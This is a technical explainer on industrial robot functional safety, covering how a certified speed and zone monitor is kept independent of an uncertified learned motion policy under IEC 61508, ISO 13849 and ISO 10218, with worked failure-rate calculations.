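# Independence between a robot's safety-rated motion monitor and the task controller it supervises

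## The monitor, the task controller and the parts they share

Software controls an industrial robot arm by calculating, many times a second, where each joint should go next. That software may be a fixed program, a motion planner or a learned policy, which is a neural network trained to turn camera images and joint readings into movements. Complex programmable systems are hard to certify as safe because, according to the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2004), engineers cannot in practice determine every way such a system might fail or test everything it might do. A learned policy is even harder to certify because nobody explicitly wrote its behaviour.

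One solution is to leave that software uncertified and put a second, much simpler device beside it. The uncertified software and the ordinary motion control that carries out its decisions together form the task controller. The second device, the safety monitor, measures the arm's motion, compares it with fixed limits and stops the robot when it exceeds one of them. The monitor's design belongs to functional safety, which the IEC defines as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment operating correctly in response to its inputs.

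The monitor protects people only if it still works when the task controller goes wrong. A fault in the task controller might disable the monitor, for instance when the policy's computer floods a network and delays the monitor's readings. Engineers call this a cascading failure. An outside event, such as a voltage surge, might also damage both at once, which is a common-cause failure. The monitor is independent if neither kind of failure can disable it.

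### One arm and two loops

In this example, a learned policy sends joint targets to a six-axis arm with a reach of 1 m. A safety controller enforces a tool speed limit of 250 mm/s and keeps the tool out of one forbidden zone, where a worker loads parts. The *Safety Functions Table* from Universal Robots, which makes arms that work close to people, gives 250 mm/s as the initial limit on tool speed while someone programs the robot.

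The control cycle starts with the policy, which might produce six new joint angles every 50 ms. An interpolator divides the path to those angles into 1 ms steps so that the joints accelerate smoothly. At each step, the motion controller compares each joint's desired angle with its measured angle and computes a correction. The drive, a power-electronics unit, converts the correction into current, the motor turns the joint, and an encoder on the motor measures the new angle. The motion controller uses that reading for its next comparison, and the policy uses it for its next decision. According to *Technical guide No 9*, constant feedback of the real position distinguishes motion control from simply commanding a motor speed.

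This loop corrects deviations from the target but does not check whether the target is sensible. If the policy commands the base joint to turn 5 degrees in 50 ms, a well-tuned arm will do it. With the arm stretched out, the tool travels at about 1.75 m/s, seven times the limit.

The monitoring cycle begins with the same physical quantity, the measured joint angles. From these and the dimensions of the arm and tool, the monitor calculates where the tool is. It can derive the speed from successive positions or directly from the joint speeds:

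v = J(q) · q̇

Here q is the list of joint angles, q̇ is the list of joint speeds, and J(q) is a matrix that depends on the arm's pose. When only the base joint turns, the formula reduces to v = ωr, where ω is the turning rate and r is the tool's distance from the axis. At full reach, the tool moves at the 250 mm/s limit when the joint turns at 14 degrees per second. With the tool 0.4 m from the axis, the joint can turn at 36 degrees per second before the tool reaches the limit. The monitor therefore needs correct data about the arm's geometry as well as the joint speeds.

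It then compares the results with the two limits and, if either is broken, switches its stop output. FANUC's *Dual Check Safety* (2019) describes this sequence for a commercial robot, where the function checks the speed of the tool centre point, the reference point on the tool, against a set limit and shuts down motor power when the speed is too high. Universal Robots also monitors the elbow, because no point on the arm between the elbow and the tool can move faster than both of them. It states a tolerance of 50 mm/s for the speed limit and 40 mm for the planes that bound a permitted space. Universal Robots' *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces* explains that these planes allow for the expected stopping distance, so the robot slows down before it reaches them.

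Some monitors also compare the arm's actual position with its reference position. ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove2* (2020) describes two processors that calculate in parallel and make this comparison. It is a good way to detect an arm that has stopped following its commands, but it does not protect against a bad command that the arm follows perfectly, which is the characteristic danger of a learned policy. The fixed limits have to guard against such commands.

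### Why the policy can stay uncertified

*LXM62FS*, Schneider Electric's manual for a safety module that fits into motor drives, explains that the standard, non-safety controller and the drive perform the movement, and the safety functions only monitor it. When the module detects a violation, it deactivates the drive's power stage and the motor comes to a stop without torque.

The safety claim for the example arm then doesn't need to describe what the policy will do. The claim is roughly that if the tool exceeds 250 mm/s, the motors lose torque within a known time, whatever targets arrive. A retrained network, a new camera or a software update that makes the policy worse will cause more stops, but the claim stays true as long as the monitor works without relying on the task controller.

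To be independent, the monitor must use a measured position, not the commanded position or the policy's own estimate. The task controller must be unable to change the limits, and the monitor's calculations must finish on time even when the policy's software hangs or uses all the computing power available to it. Delay matters as much as outright failure, because at 1.75 m/s a reading that arrives 100 ms late lets the arm travel another 175 mm before the stop begins. The stop must also work without any action by the task controller.

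A monitor may still give the task controller a chance to correct a problem. When a Universal Robots arm exceeds its force limit, the standard controller backs it off to an earlier position. Universal Robots does not count this movement as part of the safety function. The safety controller allows a fixed time for the movement before starting a stop, and the safety argument depends on that deadline.

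Certifying the policy itself would be a very different task. *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), by the German statutory accident insurers (DGUV), summarizes changes to the main standard for machine controls. It notes that the standard's software section contains no specific requirements for software that uses artificial intelligence.

The monitor limits only speed and position, so the policy can still do harm by other means, such as opening the gripper and dropping a heavy part. Universal Robots warns that its safety system does not monitor the functioning of the end effector (the gripper or other tool on the arm). Such hazards need a separate safeguard, which cannot be uncertified software.

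### How engineers grade a monitor

A safety function is a specific action that keeps a risk at an accepted level. In the example, one safety function removes torque from all six motors when the tool exceeds 250 mm/s, and another does so when the tool enters the zone. DGUV reports that the 2023 edition of ISO 13849-1 requires the designer to specify, among other things, the triggering event, the required reaction, the permitted response time and the interfaces with the machine's control system. IEC counts everything from the sensor through logic and communication to the final actuator as part of the function, so the speed function includes the encoder, the safety processor and the drive's shut-off circuit.

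Designers also state how often the function may fail. They usually measure this as PFH, the average frequency of dangerous failures per hour. A dangerous failure is one that would prevent the stop. Two common grading schemes refer to PFH. ISO 13849-1 uses performance levels (PL) from a to e, while IEC 61508 and its machinery counterpart, IEC 62061, use safety integrity levels (SIL). Lundteigen (2026) lists the two schemes side by side in *Machine Safety*. The last column here converts the upper end of each band into years of continuous operation.

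| Performance level | PFH (per hour) | Corresponding SIL | Average time between dangerous failures at the upper end |
|---|---|---|---|
| PL c | 10⁻⁶ to below 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | 38 years |
| PL d | 10⁻⁷ to below 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | 114 years |
| PL e | 10⁻⁸ to below 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | 1,142 years |

Universal Robots gives a dangerous failure rate (PFH) below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for each of its safety functions, which falls within PL d. In a fleet of a thousand arms running day and night, that allows up to about 1.6 dangerous failures of a given function per year. An hourly rate is a suitable measure for a monitor that supervises a learned policy, because the policy may push the arm past a limit every day, and a violation would then probably soon follow a monitor failure.

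A low PFH is only part of a performance level. *Functional safety of machine controls* (Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues, 2019), the handbook of a German occupational safety institute, warns that even the best failure figures are of no benefit if the designer has overlooked something fundamental, for example by using a product in the wrong environment. The same would be true of a mistake in the specification.

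ISO 13849-1 also sorts systems into categories by their structure. Texas Instruments (2022) describes Category 3 with PL d as the default for industrial robots. In a Category 3 system, no single fault causes loss of the safety function. Designers normally achieve this with two channels, each a complete path from sensor through logic to output that can stop the robot alone. Where reasonably practicable, the system must also detect the fault no later than the next time the safety function has to act. Category 3 still allows undetected faults to accumulate. If a contact welds shut in one channel and no test reveals it, the arm still stops, but it now depends entirely on the other channel.

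Diagnostic coverage expresses how good the tests are. It is the rate of dangerous failures that automatic tests detect, divided by the rate of all dangerous failures:

DC = Σλ_DD / Σλ_D

If a channel suffers 1,000 dangerous failures per billion hours and the tests detect 900 of them, its coverage is 90%, the bottom of the range that ISO 13849-1 classes as medium. Hauke and colleagues add that, after detecting a failure, the system must still reach a safe state in time.

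The safe state for the example arm is a standstill without motor power. Safe torque off (STO), a drive function, produces this state by removing the power that can generate torque in the motor. The drive may stay connected to the mains, but it can no longer push the joint or hold it up against gravity, so the arm needs brakes to hold the joint.

STO alone produces a category 0 stop, which removes drive power immediately. In a category 1 stop, the drives bring the arm to rest under control and then lose power, while in a category 2 stop they bring it to rest and stay powered. These stop categories come from a different standard, IEC 60204-1, and are unrelated to the Category 3 structure. When a Universal Robots arm exceeds a safety limit, the safe state defined by the manufacturer is a category 0 or category 1 stop, with drive power removed.

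### Two separations under one word

When a robot manufacturer describes a monitor as independent or redundant, it may mean that the monitor is separate from the task controller, or that the two channels inside the monitor are separate from each other. The traditional layout in Texas Instruments' *Dual external safety controllers* (2022) has both kinds of separation. An application processor runs the control and communication software, and two other devices, each with its own data, clock and power paths, do the safety checking.

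Either separation can exist without the other. The example monitor could have two processors that constantly check each other's results but both read the speed limit from a file on the policy's computer. If a software error changes the limit from 250 to 2,500 mm/s and the arm swings at 1.75 m/s, both channels accept the speed, and the cross-check passes because their results match. Comparing channels reveals only differences between them, so it cannot detect an error that affects both in the same way.

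In the opposite case, the monitor has its own cabinet, encoders and power supply, but only one processor. Nothing the policy does can affect the monitor, but one memory fault can still disable it without warning, and the policy's next bad target will then go unchecked.

Hauke and colleagues describe two real design errors. In the first, a designer might build two channels from two standard programmable logic controllers, the small industrial computers that run most machines. An overvoltage in their common supply could then disable both, even if they are of different makes. The second error is to join ordinary and safety software with a logical OR, which Hauke and colleagues rule out under any circumstances. If the signal permits motion and the monitor withdraws its permission while the task program still asserts its own, the OR keeps the motors on, so the arm does not stop even though both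 channels have worked correctly.

A rating such as "PL d, Category 3" mainly describes the inside of the monitor. According to Lundteigen, when the safety logic is part of the machine's own control system, ISO 13849 also requires the manufacturer to demonstrate that non-safety functions cannot block or delay the safety functions, whether the equipment is working properly or faulty. A buyer who plans to connect a learned policy should ask for that demonstration in addition to the rating.

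### What the two sides have in common

Commercial robots rarely separate the monitor completely from the task controller, because of cost and space. FANUC's *Controls Integration* presents it as an advantage that redundant safety processors monitor the robot's motion without external sensors or added hardware. Futrell (2024), in *Detailed Introduction to Dual Check Safety (DCS) in Robotic Work Cells*, says the same system checks servo motor data inside the robot controller. In the system described in B&R's *Safety functions*, the safety controller can request the motor encoder's speed over a safety network. Adding a second encoder does not guarantee independence either. Rockwell Automation's *Encoder Considerations* tells users who want a SIL 3 rating from two encoders of the same type to consider whether the two are sufficiently independent.

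Whether a shared part is tolerable depends on how it fails. Safety designers arrange circuits so that a missing signal leads to a stop, and B&R's drives switch off torque and power whenever an error occurs. A dead encoder or a cut cable then interrupts production without hurting anyone. Failures are dangerous when they leave a believable signal in place. For example, if the monitor and the task controller share a clock that runs 20% fast, the robot follows a path planned at 250 mm/s at 300 mm/s. The monitor divides the distance by the same wrong time, so it still calculates 250 mm/s.

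The table goes through the parts that the task controller and the monitor may share in the example arm.

| Shared part | What both sides use it for | Effect of losing it or of a fault in it |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | Joint angles | No signal leads to a stop. A plausible wrong angle sends the arm to the wrong place while the monitor calculates a permitted position. |
| Processor | Motion control and limit checks | A crash ends the checks, and the drives may go on executing the last command. Overload delays the checks. |
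| Memory | Targets, measurements and limits | A stray write by the policy's software can change a limit without any visible error. |
| Network | Targets, joint angles and stop commands | Silence leads to a stop if the monitor treats missing messages as a fault. Old or repeated messages make it check a position the arm has already left. |
| Power supply | Electricity for both computers | An outage removes torque, and the brakes must hold the arm. An overvoltage can damage both computers while the motors still have power. |
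| Clock | Timing of motion steps and speed calculation | A stopped clock halts both sides. A fast clock speeds up the arm and hides the increase from the monitor. |
| Kinematic data | Link lengths and tool dimensions | Without valid data the monitor cannot locate the tool. If the stored tool is 100 mm too short, the real tip can be 100 mm inside the zone before the monitor finds a violation. |
| Drive | Motor current and STO | A drive that loses power produces no torque. A fault in its shut-off circuit can leave torque on the motor after the monitor has called for a stop. |
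| Brake | Holding the arm at standstill | After a correct stop the arm can sink under its own weight. The same happens if the task controller can keep the brake open. |

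## What the standards require and how independence is shown

IEC 61508, the general functional safety standard for electronic and programmable systems, sets conditions that a robot builder must meet to leave a policy uncertified, and declaring the policy unrelated to safety is not enough. The standard calls the machine the equipment under control, and its definition of that equipment's control system fits the task controller well. The British Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC) quotes the definition as a system that responds to signals from the equipment or an operator and generates outputs that make the equipment work as desired. SCSC's examples include a road vehicle's control system together with its driver. The definition evidently doesn't depend on how the system makes decisions, so it covers a neural network as well as a fixed program.

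### Conditions for leaving the controller uncertified

The conditions are in clause 7.5.2.4 of Part 1, in the first edition's numbering. They apply when failures of the control system place demands on a safety system, as happens whenever a bad target makes the example arm exceed 250 mm/s. In the wording of IEC (1997), the designer must then:

- support the dangerous failure rate claimed for the control system with operating experience from a similar application, a reliability analysis by a recognised procedure, or an industry database for generic equipment;
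- claim a rate no lower than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour;
- determine all reasonably foreseeable dangerous failure modes and take them into account in the safety requirements;
- keep the control system separate and independent from the safety systems and other means of reducing risk.

Omron's *Do Control Systems That Place Demands On A Safety-Related System Have To...* reproduces a shorter IEC summary from 2005 that lists the same four conditions. The standard's second edition replaced the first in 2010, so a safety case written today should use the second edition's clause number and exact wording.

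A designer may claim a failure rate for the policy no lower than one failure in 100,000 hours, or about 11 years of continuous operation, which is the bottom of SIL 1. Anyone who claims a lower rate is relying on the controller for safety, so the controller itself becomes safety-related and must meet the requirements for the level claimed. The same applies if the designer cannot meet one of the other conditions.

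Suppose the builder of the example arm advertises that the policy breaks the speed limit only once in 500,000 hours. Advertising the figure triggers no requirements under this clause, but if the builder uses it to justify a weaker monitor, the policy and the computer it runs on must meet the requirements for SIL 1.

### What evidence a learned policy can supply

An industry database gives failure rates for generic parts such as relays and power supplies, but a trained network has no generic equivalent. Reliability analysis combines the failure rates of components that break or wear out, but an unusual shadow can lead a policy to swing the arm towards a worker without any component having broken. IEC accepts that reliability prediction can quantify only the hardware side of safety integrity, and that design errors call for qualitative judgement.

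That leaves operating experience. Suppose a fleet of arms runs for T hours without a dangerous failure by the policy. If such failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence that the rate is below 10⁻⁵ per hour, this chance must be no more than 5% at that rate:

T = ln 20 / 10⁻⁵ ≈ 300,000 hours

One arm would need 34 years of continuous operation, and a hundred arms would need a little over four months. A single dangerous failure in that time raises the requirement to about 474,000 hours. A large fleet could accumulate those hours, but if the policy were retrained, it would be unclear whether the earlier hours still count.

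Research evaluations are much smaller. *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) tests a safety filter for vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and written instructions into movements. Its benchmark with static hazards has 1,600 simulated episodes per configuration. If each episode lasted a minute and none contained a dangerous failure, the resulting 27 hours would support an upper limit of about 0.11 dangerous failures per hour, roughly ten thousand times higher than 10⁻⁵ per hour. Simulated episodes are also a weak substitute for operating experience.

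Failures are hard to count because when an operator takes over from a robot, nobody learns how the episode would have ended. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of 500 episodes with 12 interventions and no known adverse outcome. The true share of adverse outcomes in that sample could be anywhere from zero to 2.4%. If all 12 interventions count as failures, the 95% upper confidence bound on the policy's failure rate is about 3.9%. That bound assumes the episodes are independent of one another, but episodes from the same robot or work shift may not be. The mix of tasks also affects the measured success rate. In another of the paper's examples, the overall rate falls from 96.2% to 94.25% when the mix includes more of the harder tasks, although neither the policy nor the robot has changed.

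A designer can still use a learned policy, because the clause sets no upper limit on the assumed failure rate. The builder of the example arm can assume that the policy breaks the speed limit once an hour. Modest evidence is enough to support such a pessimistic assumption: two monitor stops in 40 hours of trials would give a 95% upper bound of about 0.16 per hour. The monitor must then be reliable enough for hourly demands, and its PFH becomes a fair estimate of how often the arm moves too fast without being stopped.

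In an IEC example, an early analysis finds that a safety valve can fail open or fail closed. The detailed design of its control system later shows that the valve can also oscillate, which leads to a new sequence of hazardous events. Nobody can list every internal cause of a policy's mistakes, but its failure modes can be listed from its output, which is only six joint angles every 50 ms. Those angles can be too far from the arm's present position, inside the forbidden zone, late, missing or repeated. A cautious designer assumes that any angles can arrive at any time.

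They can also oscillate. If the base joint's target alternates by 0.3 degrees every 50 ms and the joint follows smoothly, the tool of a fully stretched arm shakes ten times a second. The tool's speed peaks at about 165 mm/s, well below the limit, but its acceleration is close to that of gravity. That might shake a heavy part out of the gripper without breaking either limit, so the safety requirements have to list this failure mode separately.

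### When the policy and the monitor share a system

IEC gives a useful checklist for the separation condition elsewhere in the same part. Safety systems count as independent of each other if they use different methods and different types of equipment, are physically separate, and share no procedures for operation, maintenance or testing. They must also not share parts or services, such as a power supply, whose failure could make all of them fail dangerously. The list covers several safety systems protecting the same machine, but its criteria apply just as well to the boundary between a monitor and a task controller.

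A typical commercial robot, with one set of encoders and one cabinet, would not pass every item. As an alternative, IEC allows an analysis showing that the probability of a dependent failure is sufficiently low compared with the overall safety requirement, but it gives no number for "sufficiently low".

Under Part 2 of IEC 61508, if a system performs both safety and non-safety functions, all its hardware and software count as safety-related unless the designer shows that the two kinds of function are sufficiently independent. If the designer installs the monitoring program on the task controller's computer without showing this, the operating system, the graphics driver and the neural network must all meet the monitor's safety integrity level (SIL). Part 1 has a similar rule for safety functions with different SILs. If an emergency stop at SIL 1 shares code with a speed limit at SIL 2, and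 the designer cannot show that the two functions are independent, the shared code must meet SIL 2.

Part 3, on software, describes a diverse monitor, which is a separately specified program that watches another program. The monitor may run on the same computer as the program it watches, provided that the two are independent, or on a separate computer. On the same computer, independence depends on partitioning, which restricts the memory and processor time each program can use. A separate computer keeps running when the policy's computer crashes, but it can still share an encoder or power supply with it.

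Designers of chemical plants have faced this choice for longer than designers of robot cells. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) sorts chemical plants' control and safety systems into four architectures. The last column of the table gives the equivalent of each for the example arm.

| Architecture | What control and safety have in common | Equivalent for the arm |
|---|---|---|
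| Air-gapped | No logic, network or engineering workstation | A safety controller with its own cabinet, wiring and laptop |
| Interfaced | A simple data link | The same, with a serial line that reports stops to the policy |
| Integrated | A network, and sometimes an engineering workstation | A separate safety controller on the robot's network, which engineers configure from the policy's workstation |
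| Common | The logic controller itself | Monitoring and motion software inside one robot controller |

The 61508 Association considers separation self-evident in air-gapped and interfaced systems but less so in integrated ones. It considers independence harder to show in common systems, where control and safety code may run on the same processor. It notes that products of all four types carry third-party certification to IEC 61508, so a buyer cannot tell from the certificate which type a product is.

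One of its reasons for separation is that engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system, and separation lets them do so without disturbing the safety system. This benefits a team that retrains a learned policy every week more than it benefits a chemical plant.

### Freedom from interference is the weaker claim

Suppliers sometimes offer "freedom from interference" as though it meant independence. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, separates the two more clearly than the machinery standards do. exida, a functional safety consultancy, explains the definitions in its 2011 edition. Failures A and B are dependent if the probability of both cannot be expressed as the product of their separate probabilities:

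P(A and B) ≠ P(A) · P(B)

Every dependent failure is either cascading or common-cause. Elements have freedom from interference if no cascading failure between them violates a safety goal. They are independent if, in addition, no common-cause failure violates a safety goal. Dependent failures that violate no safety goal do not rule out either property. The table applies these definitions to four events in the example arm, treating each as the only event that can occur.

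| Event | Type of failure | Freedom from interference | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's computer crashes, and the monitor stops the arm because an expected message is missing | Cascading, harmless | Yes | Yes |
| The policy's computer floods the network, and the monitor checks old joint angles | Cascading, dangerous | No | No |
| A mains failure shuts down both computers and the drives, and the brakes hold the arm | Common-cause, harmless | Yes | Yes |
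| A voltage surge damages both computers while the drives stay on | Common-cause, dangerous | Yes | No |

Freedom from interference is not enough for a robot. Even if a supplier proved that no fault in the policy's computer can reach the monitor, a single surge could still leave the arm moving unsupervised.

exida also warns of a trap in the vocabulary. Another part of ISO 26262 uses "interference" only for a cascade from an element with a lower safety grade, or none, to one with a higher grade. A short circuit in one of the monitor's two equally graded channels might disable the other. That would not be interference in this narrow sense, but the channels would still lack freedom from interference. A buyer should therefore ask which elements a supplier's claim covers and whether it includes common causes.

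### What robot standards and European law add

Unlike IEC 61508, ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, specifies how reliable a particular robot function should be. ISO revised the standard in February 2025. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the previous edition required PL d and Category 3 for safety-related control functions in general. The new edition largely replaces this rule with a default level for each function.

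Reduced speed, which limits the arm to 250 mm/s or less, is mandatory and defaults to PL d or SIL 2. The protective stop, which halts the robot when a device such as a light curtain detects someone, has the same default, while the emergency stop defaults to PL c or SIL 1. A designer may choose another level after a more comprehensive risk assessment. A builder can no longer assume that every robot safety function has the two-channel structure typical of Category 3, so they need to ask about structure as well as performance level.

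The revision also divides robots into two classes. IBF Solutions describes Class I as very weak robots that can reasonably be judged to pose no significant hazard, with control requirements usually at PL b. That level allows up to 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, ten times the upper limit of PL d. Class II covers all other robots and would normally include the example arm, which can swing its tool at 1.75 m/s. The published contents list for Part 1 (ISO, 2025) has separate subclauses on the parameterization of safety functions, their communications and electromagnetic compatibility. A task controller could disturb a monitor in any of these three areas.

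On 7 September 2026 the European Commission listed both parts of the standard in the EU's Official Journal, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2015. IBF Solutions says a manufacturer who applies them can now presume conformity with the health and safety requirements they cover in the 2006 Machinery Directive. The listing had been in doubt because of a copyright dispute that followed a ruling by the European Court of Justice.

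Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace that directive in January 2027. It requires that control systems with self-evolving behaviour do not make a machine act outside its defined task and movement space. It also requires outside assessment for safety components whose self-evolving behaviour relies on machine learning. The term "self-evolving" is a better fit for a policy that keeps learning during operation than for one frozen before delivery. In either case, the assessment requirement applies only to machine learning that ensures a safety function, so keeping the policy out of the safety function has legal as well as technical value.

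ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report on AI, distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function and using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls. The example arm is the second case. The report's guidance is not binding, but a follow-up project, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is intended to turn it into requirements.

IEC 61508 may also change. The catalogue entry for Part 2 of the current edition gives a stability date of 2026 (IEC, 2010). According to the edition's foreword, the committee leaves the text unchanged until the stability date and then confirms, withdraws, replaces or amends it (IEC, 2010). A builder starting a multi-year project should record which edition its independence argument uses.

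### Working through the example arm

Engineers show independence through dependent-failure analysis, which exida describes as a way to determine whether a single event or cause can violate a safety goal between elements that should be independent. In the example, suppose the policy's computer, the motion controller and the monitor are separate devices in one cabinet. They share a 24-volt supply, the encoders, a network and the laptop engineers use for settings.

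The analysis starts with a list of everything the monitor and the task controller share, including cooling air, maintenance staff, test procedures and other things that wiring diagrams don't show. The engineer then traces the effects of each task controller fault through every connection to the monitor, until either the arm stops or the monitor fails undetected.

For example, a software error could send uncompressed camera images over the shared network and delay the joint angles. If the monitor stops the arm as soon as an angle is more than 20 ms late, a tool moving at 1.75 m/s can travel an extra 35 mm before the stop begins. The engineer has to add those 35 mm to the margin around the forbidden zone.

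To find common causes, the engineer works in the other direction, starting from each shared element and tracing its effects on both sides. Both searches are necessary because heat, for example, can cause either kind of failure. The failure is cascading if the policy's processor runs at full load and heats the cabinet until the monitor malfunctions, and common-cause if the cabinet fan breaks and both devices overheat. One measure may deal with both, but an engineer who looks only for faults in the policy's computer would miss the fan.

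Each dangerous path then needs a countermeasure and a test. One such test is fault injection, in which engineers deliberately cause a fault and check that the system responds as specified.

| Shared element | How it could defeat the monitor | Measure | Injected fault and required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | Camera traffic delays the joint angles | The monitor stops the arm when an angle is more than 20 ms late | Flood the network during a fast movement. Torque must disappear within the specified time. |
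| 24-volt supply | An overvoltage damages both computers | A protective circuit cuts off the supply and the drives' torque | Raise the voltage in steps on a test rig. The circuit must act before the monitor leaves its rated range. |
| Cabinet cooling | The monitor overheats and miscalculates | A temperature switch in the stop circuit | Disconnect the fan with the policy at full load. The arm must stop before the monitor exceeds its rated temperature. |
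| Encoder | A 3-degree error at the base joint misplaces the tool by 52 mm at full reach | A second measurement of the joint | Add 3 degrees to the signal that both sides receive. The comparison must stop the arm. |
| Settings laptop | One person enters the same wrong tool length on both sides | A second person checks the tool against a physical mark | Fit a tool 100 mm longer than the stored value. The check must reveal it before automatic operation. |

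The draft third edition of ISO 13849-2, from ISO (2026), requires a documented justification whenever an engineer excludes a fault as too improbable to need a measure. Under the draft, a builder who buys a validated subsystem need not validate its internal safety principles again, but must still validate whatever affects the subsystem's integration, such as the parameters for the inputs of a certified safety controller. For the example arm, that leaves mainly the monitor's connections, supply, surroundings and settings to examine.

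Some risk usually remains. Suppose the builder estimates that surges too strong for the protective circuit would disable the monitor at a rate of 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is 5% of the 10⁻⁶ per hour that PL d allows, which seems easy to defend as "sufficiently low", whereas half the allowance would be much harder to defend. The scoring list in Annex F of ISO 13849-1 doesn't show whether the remaining risk is low enough, since it rates protection against common causes inside the monitor.

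The weak point is that the list of shared elements may be incomplete. In the mailing-list discussion *Separating critical software modules from non-critical software modules*, Ladkin (2013) agreed that IEC 61508 requires an analysis of non-interference, but asked "how is it established that it is done well?" Fault injection is only a partial answer, because it can show that the 20 ms timeout works but cannot reveal a shared element that nobody thought of.

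It helps to have other people look for omissions. The 61508 Association prefers separate teams, documents and test procedures for control and safety, and wants testers to be sufficiently independent. It warns that in integrated and common systems, the same person may design and maintain both control and safety. In a small robotics company, that person may also have trained the policy.

### Counting the hazards that still depend on the policy

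Dependent-failure analysis examines one monitor closely, but a robot has hazards that its monitor does not cover. Yang and colleagues propose a simple way to keep track of them. The builder takes the list of hazards that the risk assessment judged intolerable and calculates the share with at least one policy-independent barrier:

coverage = hazards with a policy-independent barrier / all intolerable hazards

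A barrier counts if its action does not rely on the learned policy. Examples are a safety-rated stop, a mechanical limit and an independently enforced speed restriction.

Suppose the assessment for the example arm finds five intolerable hazards. The monitor covers excessive speed and entry into the loading zone, and an interlock prevents the arm from restarting while someone is in the cell. Only the policy prevents the gripper from dropping a heavy part or the arm from slowly crushing a hand against a fixture. Coverage is therefore 3/5, or 60%. A separate circuit that allows the gripper to open only over the delivery table would raise coverage to 80%.

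Yang and colleagues say that the figure doesn't measure remaining risk or readiness for certification, and that a barrier is only as dependable as its sensing, timing and signal path. The figure also depends on how the builder writes the list. Splitting the loading zone into left and right halves, each with its own hazard, would raise coverage from 60% to 67% without making anyone safer.

A more serious limitation for this subject is that the definition considers only independence from the policy. A monitor that shares its encoder, clock and power supply with the motion controller still counts, because it can act without the policy. High coverage therefore shows which hazards have a barrier, but each barrier still needs its own dependent-failure analysis.

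The measure is most useful when the policy changes. Yang and colleagues argue that a new policy can invalidate part of the safety evidence for a hazard without an independent barrier, and the builder may have to produce new evidence. If the hazard has an independent barrier, the builder mainly needs to revalidate when the barrier itself, its sensing coverage, its timing assumptions or the robot's operating conditions change. After retraining the policy, the builder of the example arm would repeat the tests for dropped parts and crushed hands but could keep the evidence for the speed limit.

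Some safety monitors are harder to separate from the policy. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that checks a robot's movements against a learned function meant to separate safe states from unsafe ones. The check takes as little as 0.42 ms per step, and the alarms are useful. In one experiment, collecting data and updating the system reduced unsafe runs among the faulty trajectories from 46.11% to 0.56%. But the monitor depends on both the policy and the learned function, and the researchers retrained the two together on one of the test systems. A builder who relied on such a monitor for the speed limit would have to reconsider the evidence for the monitor after each retraining.

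A policy update may require hardware changes even if the speed limit stays at 250 mm/s. A larger neural network may need a more powerful graphics processor, which puts more heat into the cabinet and draws more current from the shared supply. It may also use another camera, which adds traffic to the data network that carries the joint angles. After such changes, the builder has to repeat the cooling, supply and data network tests before relying on the old evidence.

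## Calculating the chance that both fail

The builder of the example arm has to calculate the chance of two joint failures. In the first, both channels inside the monitor fail, which leaves the arm without a monitor. In the second, the policy breaks a limit while the monitor isn't working, so nothing stops the arm. The machinery standards give ready-made methods for calculating the first, and the result is the PFH on a monitor's data sheet. For the second, the builder has to combine that PFH with the policy's behaviour and the faults that the monitor and the task controller share.

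### Splitting a channel's failures

Two channels protect less well than their separate failure rates suggest, because some causes strike both. Engineers usually account for this with the beta-factor model, which Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, trace to K. N. Fleming in 1975. The model takes one channel's rate of dangerous failures, λ, and splits it into failures that affect only that channel and failures that affect both:

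λ = λ_separate + λ_shared

The beta factor is the shared part as a fraction of the whole:

β = λ_shared / λ

Each channel therefore fails alone at a rate of (1 − β)λ, and both fail together at a rate of βλ. The model assumes that a shared cause always disables every channel.

Suppose each channel of the example monitor has a mean time to dangerous failure of 100 years. A year has 8,760 hours, so:

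λ = 1 / (100 × 8,760) ≈ 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ per hour

The 100 years is an average, and about 18% of such channels would fail dangerously within 20 years. If β is 2%, both channels fail together at a rate of 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, or once every 5,000 years.

A builder can't lower this λ by buying better parts. According to ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), a technical report on calculating PFH, ISO 13849-1 caps the mean time to dangerous failure at 100 years per channel for every category except Category 4, so a Category 3 channel that would average 400 years is counted as 100.

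### Two channels with diagnostics

For two identical channels that test themselves or each other, IEC 62061 gives a formula that simplifies to:

PFH = (1 − β)² λ² [DC · T₂ + (1 − DC) · T₁] + βλ

DC is the diagnostic coverage, and T₂ is the time between automatic tests. T₁ is the monitor's working life, or the time between thorough manual checks (proof tests) if that is shorter.

The first part of the formula covers two separate failures in succession. Either channel can fail first, so the first failure occurs at a rate of 2(1 − β)λ. A failure that the tests can detect lasts half a test interval, T₂/2, on average. One that they can't detect lasts until the end of the monitor's life, which is T₁/2 away on average. During that time the other channel fails at a rate of (1 − β)λ. Multiplying these quantities and cancelling the 2s gives the first part. The second part, βλ, adds the failures that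 affect both channels at once.

With 90% coverage, a test every hour and a life of 20 years, or 175,200 hours, a β of 2% gives:

PFH = 0.98² × (1.14 × 10⁻⁶)² × [0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 175,200] + 0.02 × 1.14 × 10⁻⁶

PFH ≈ 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ + 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

The table repeats the calculation for other values of β.

| β | Two separate failures (per hour) | Shared failures (per hour) | PFH (per hour) | Range |
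|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |
| 2% | 2.2 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |
| 5% | 2.1 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁸ | PL e |
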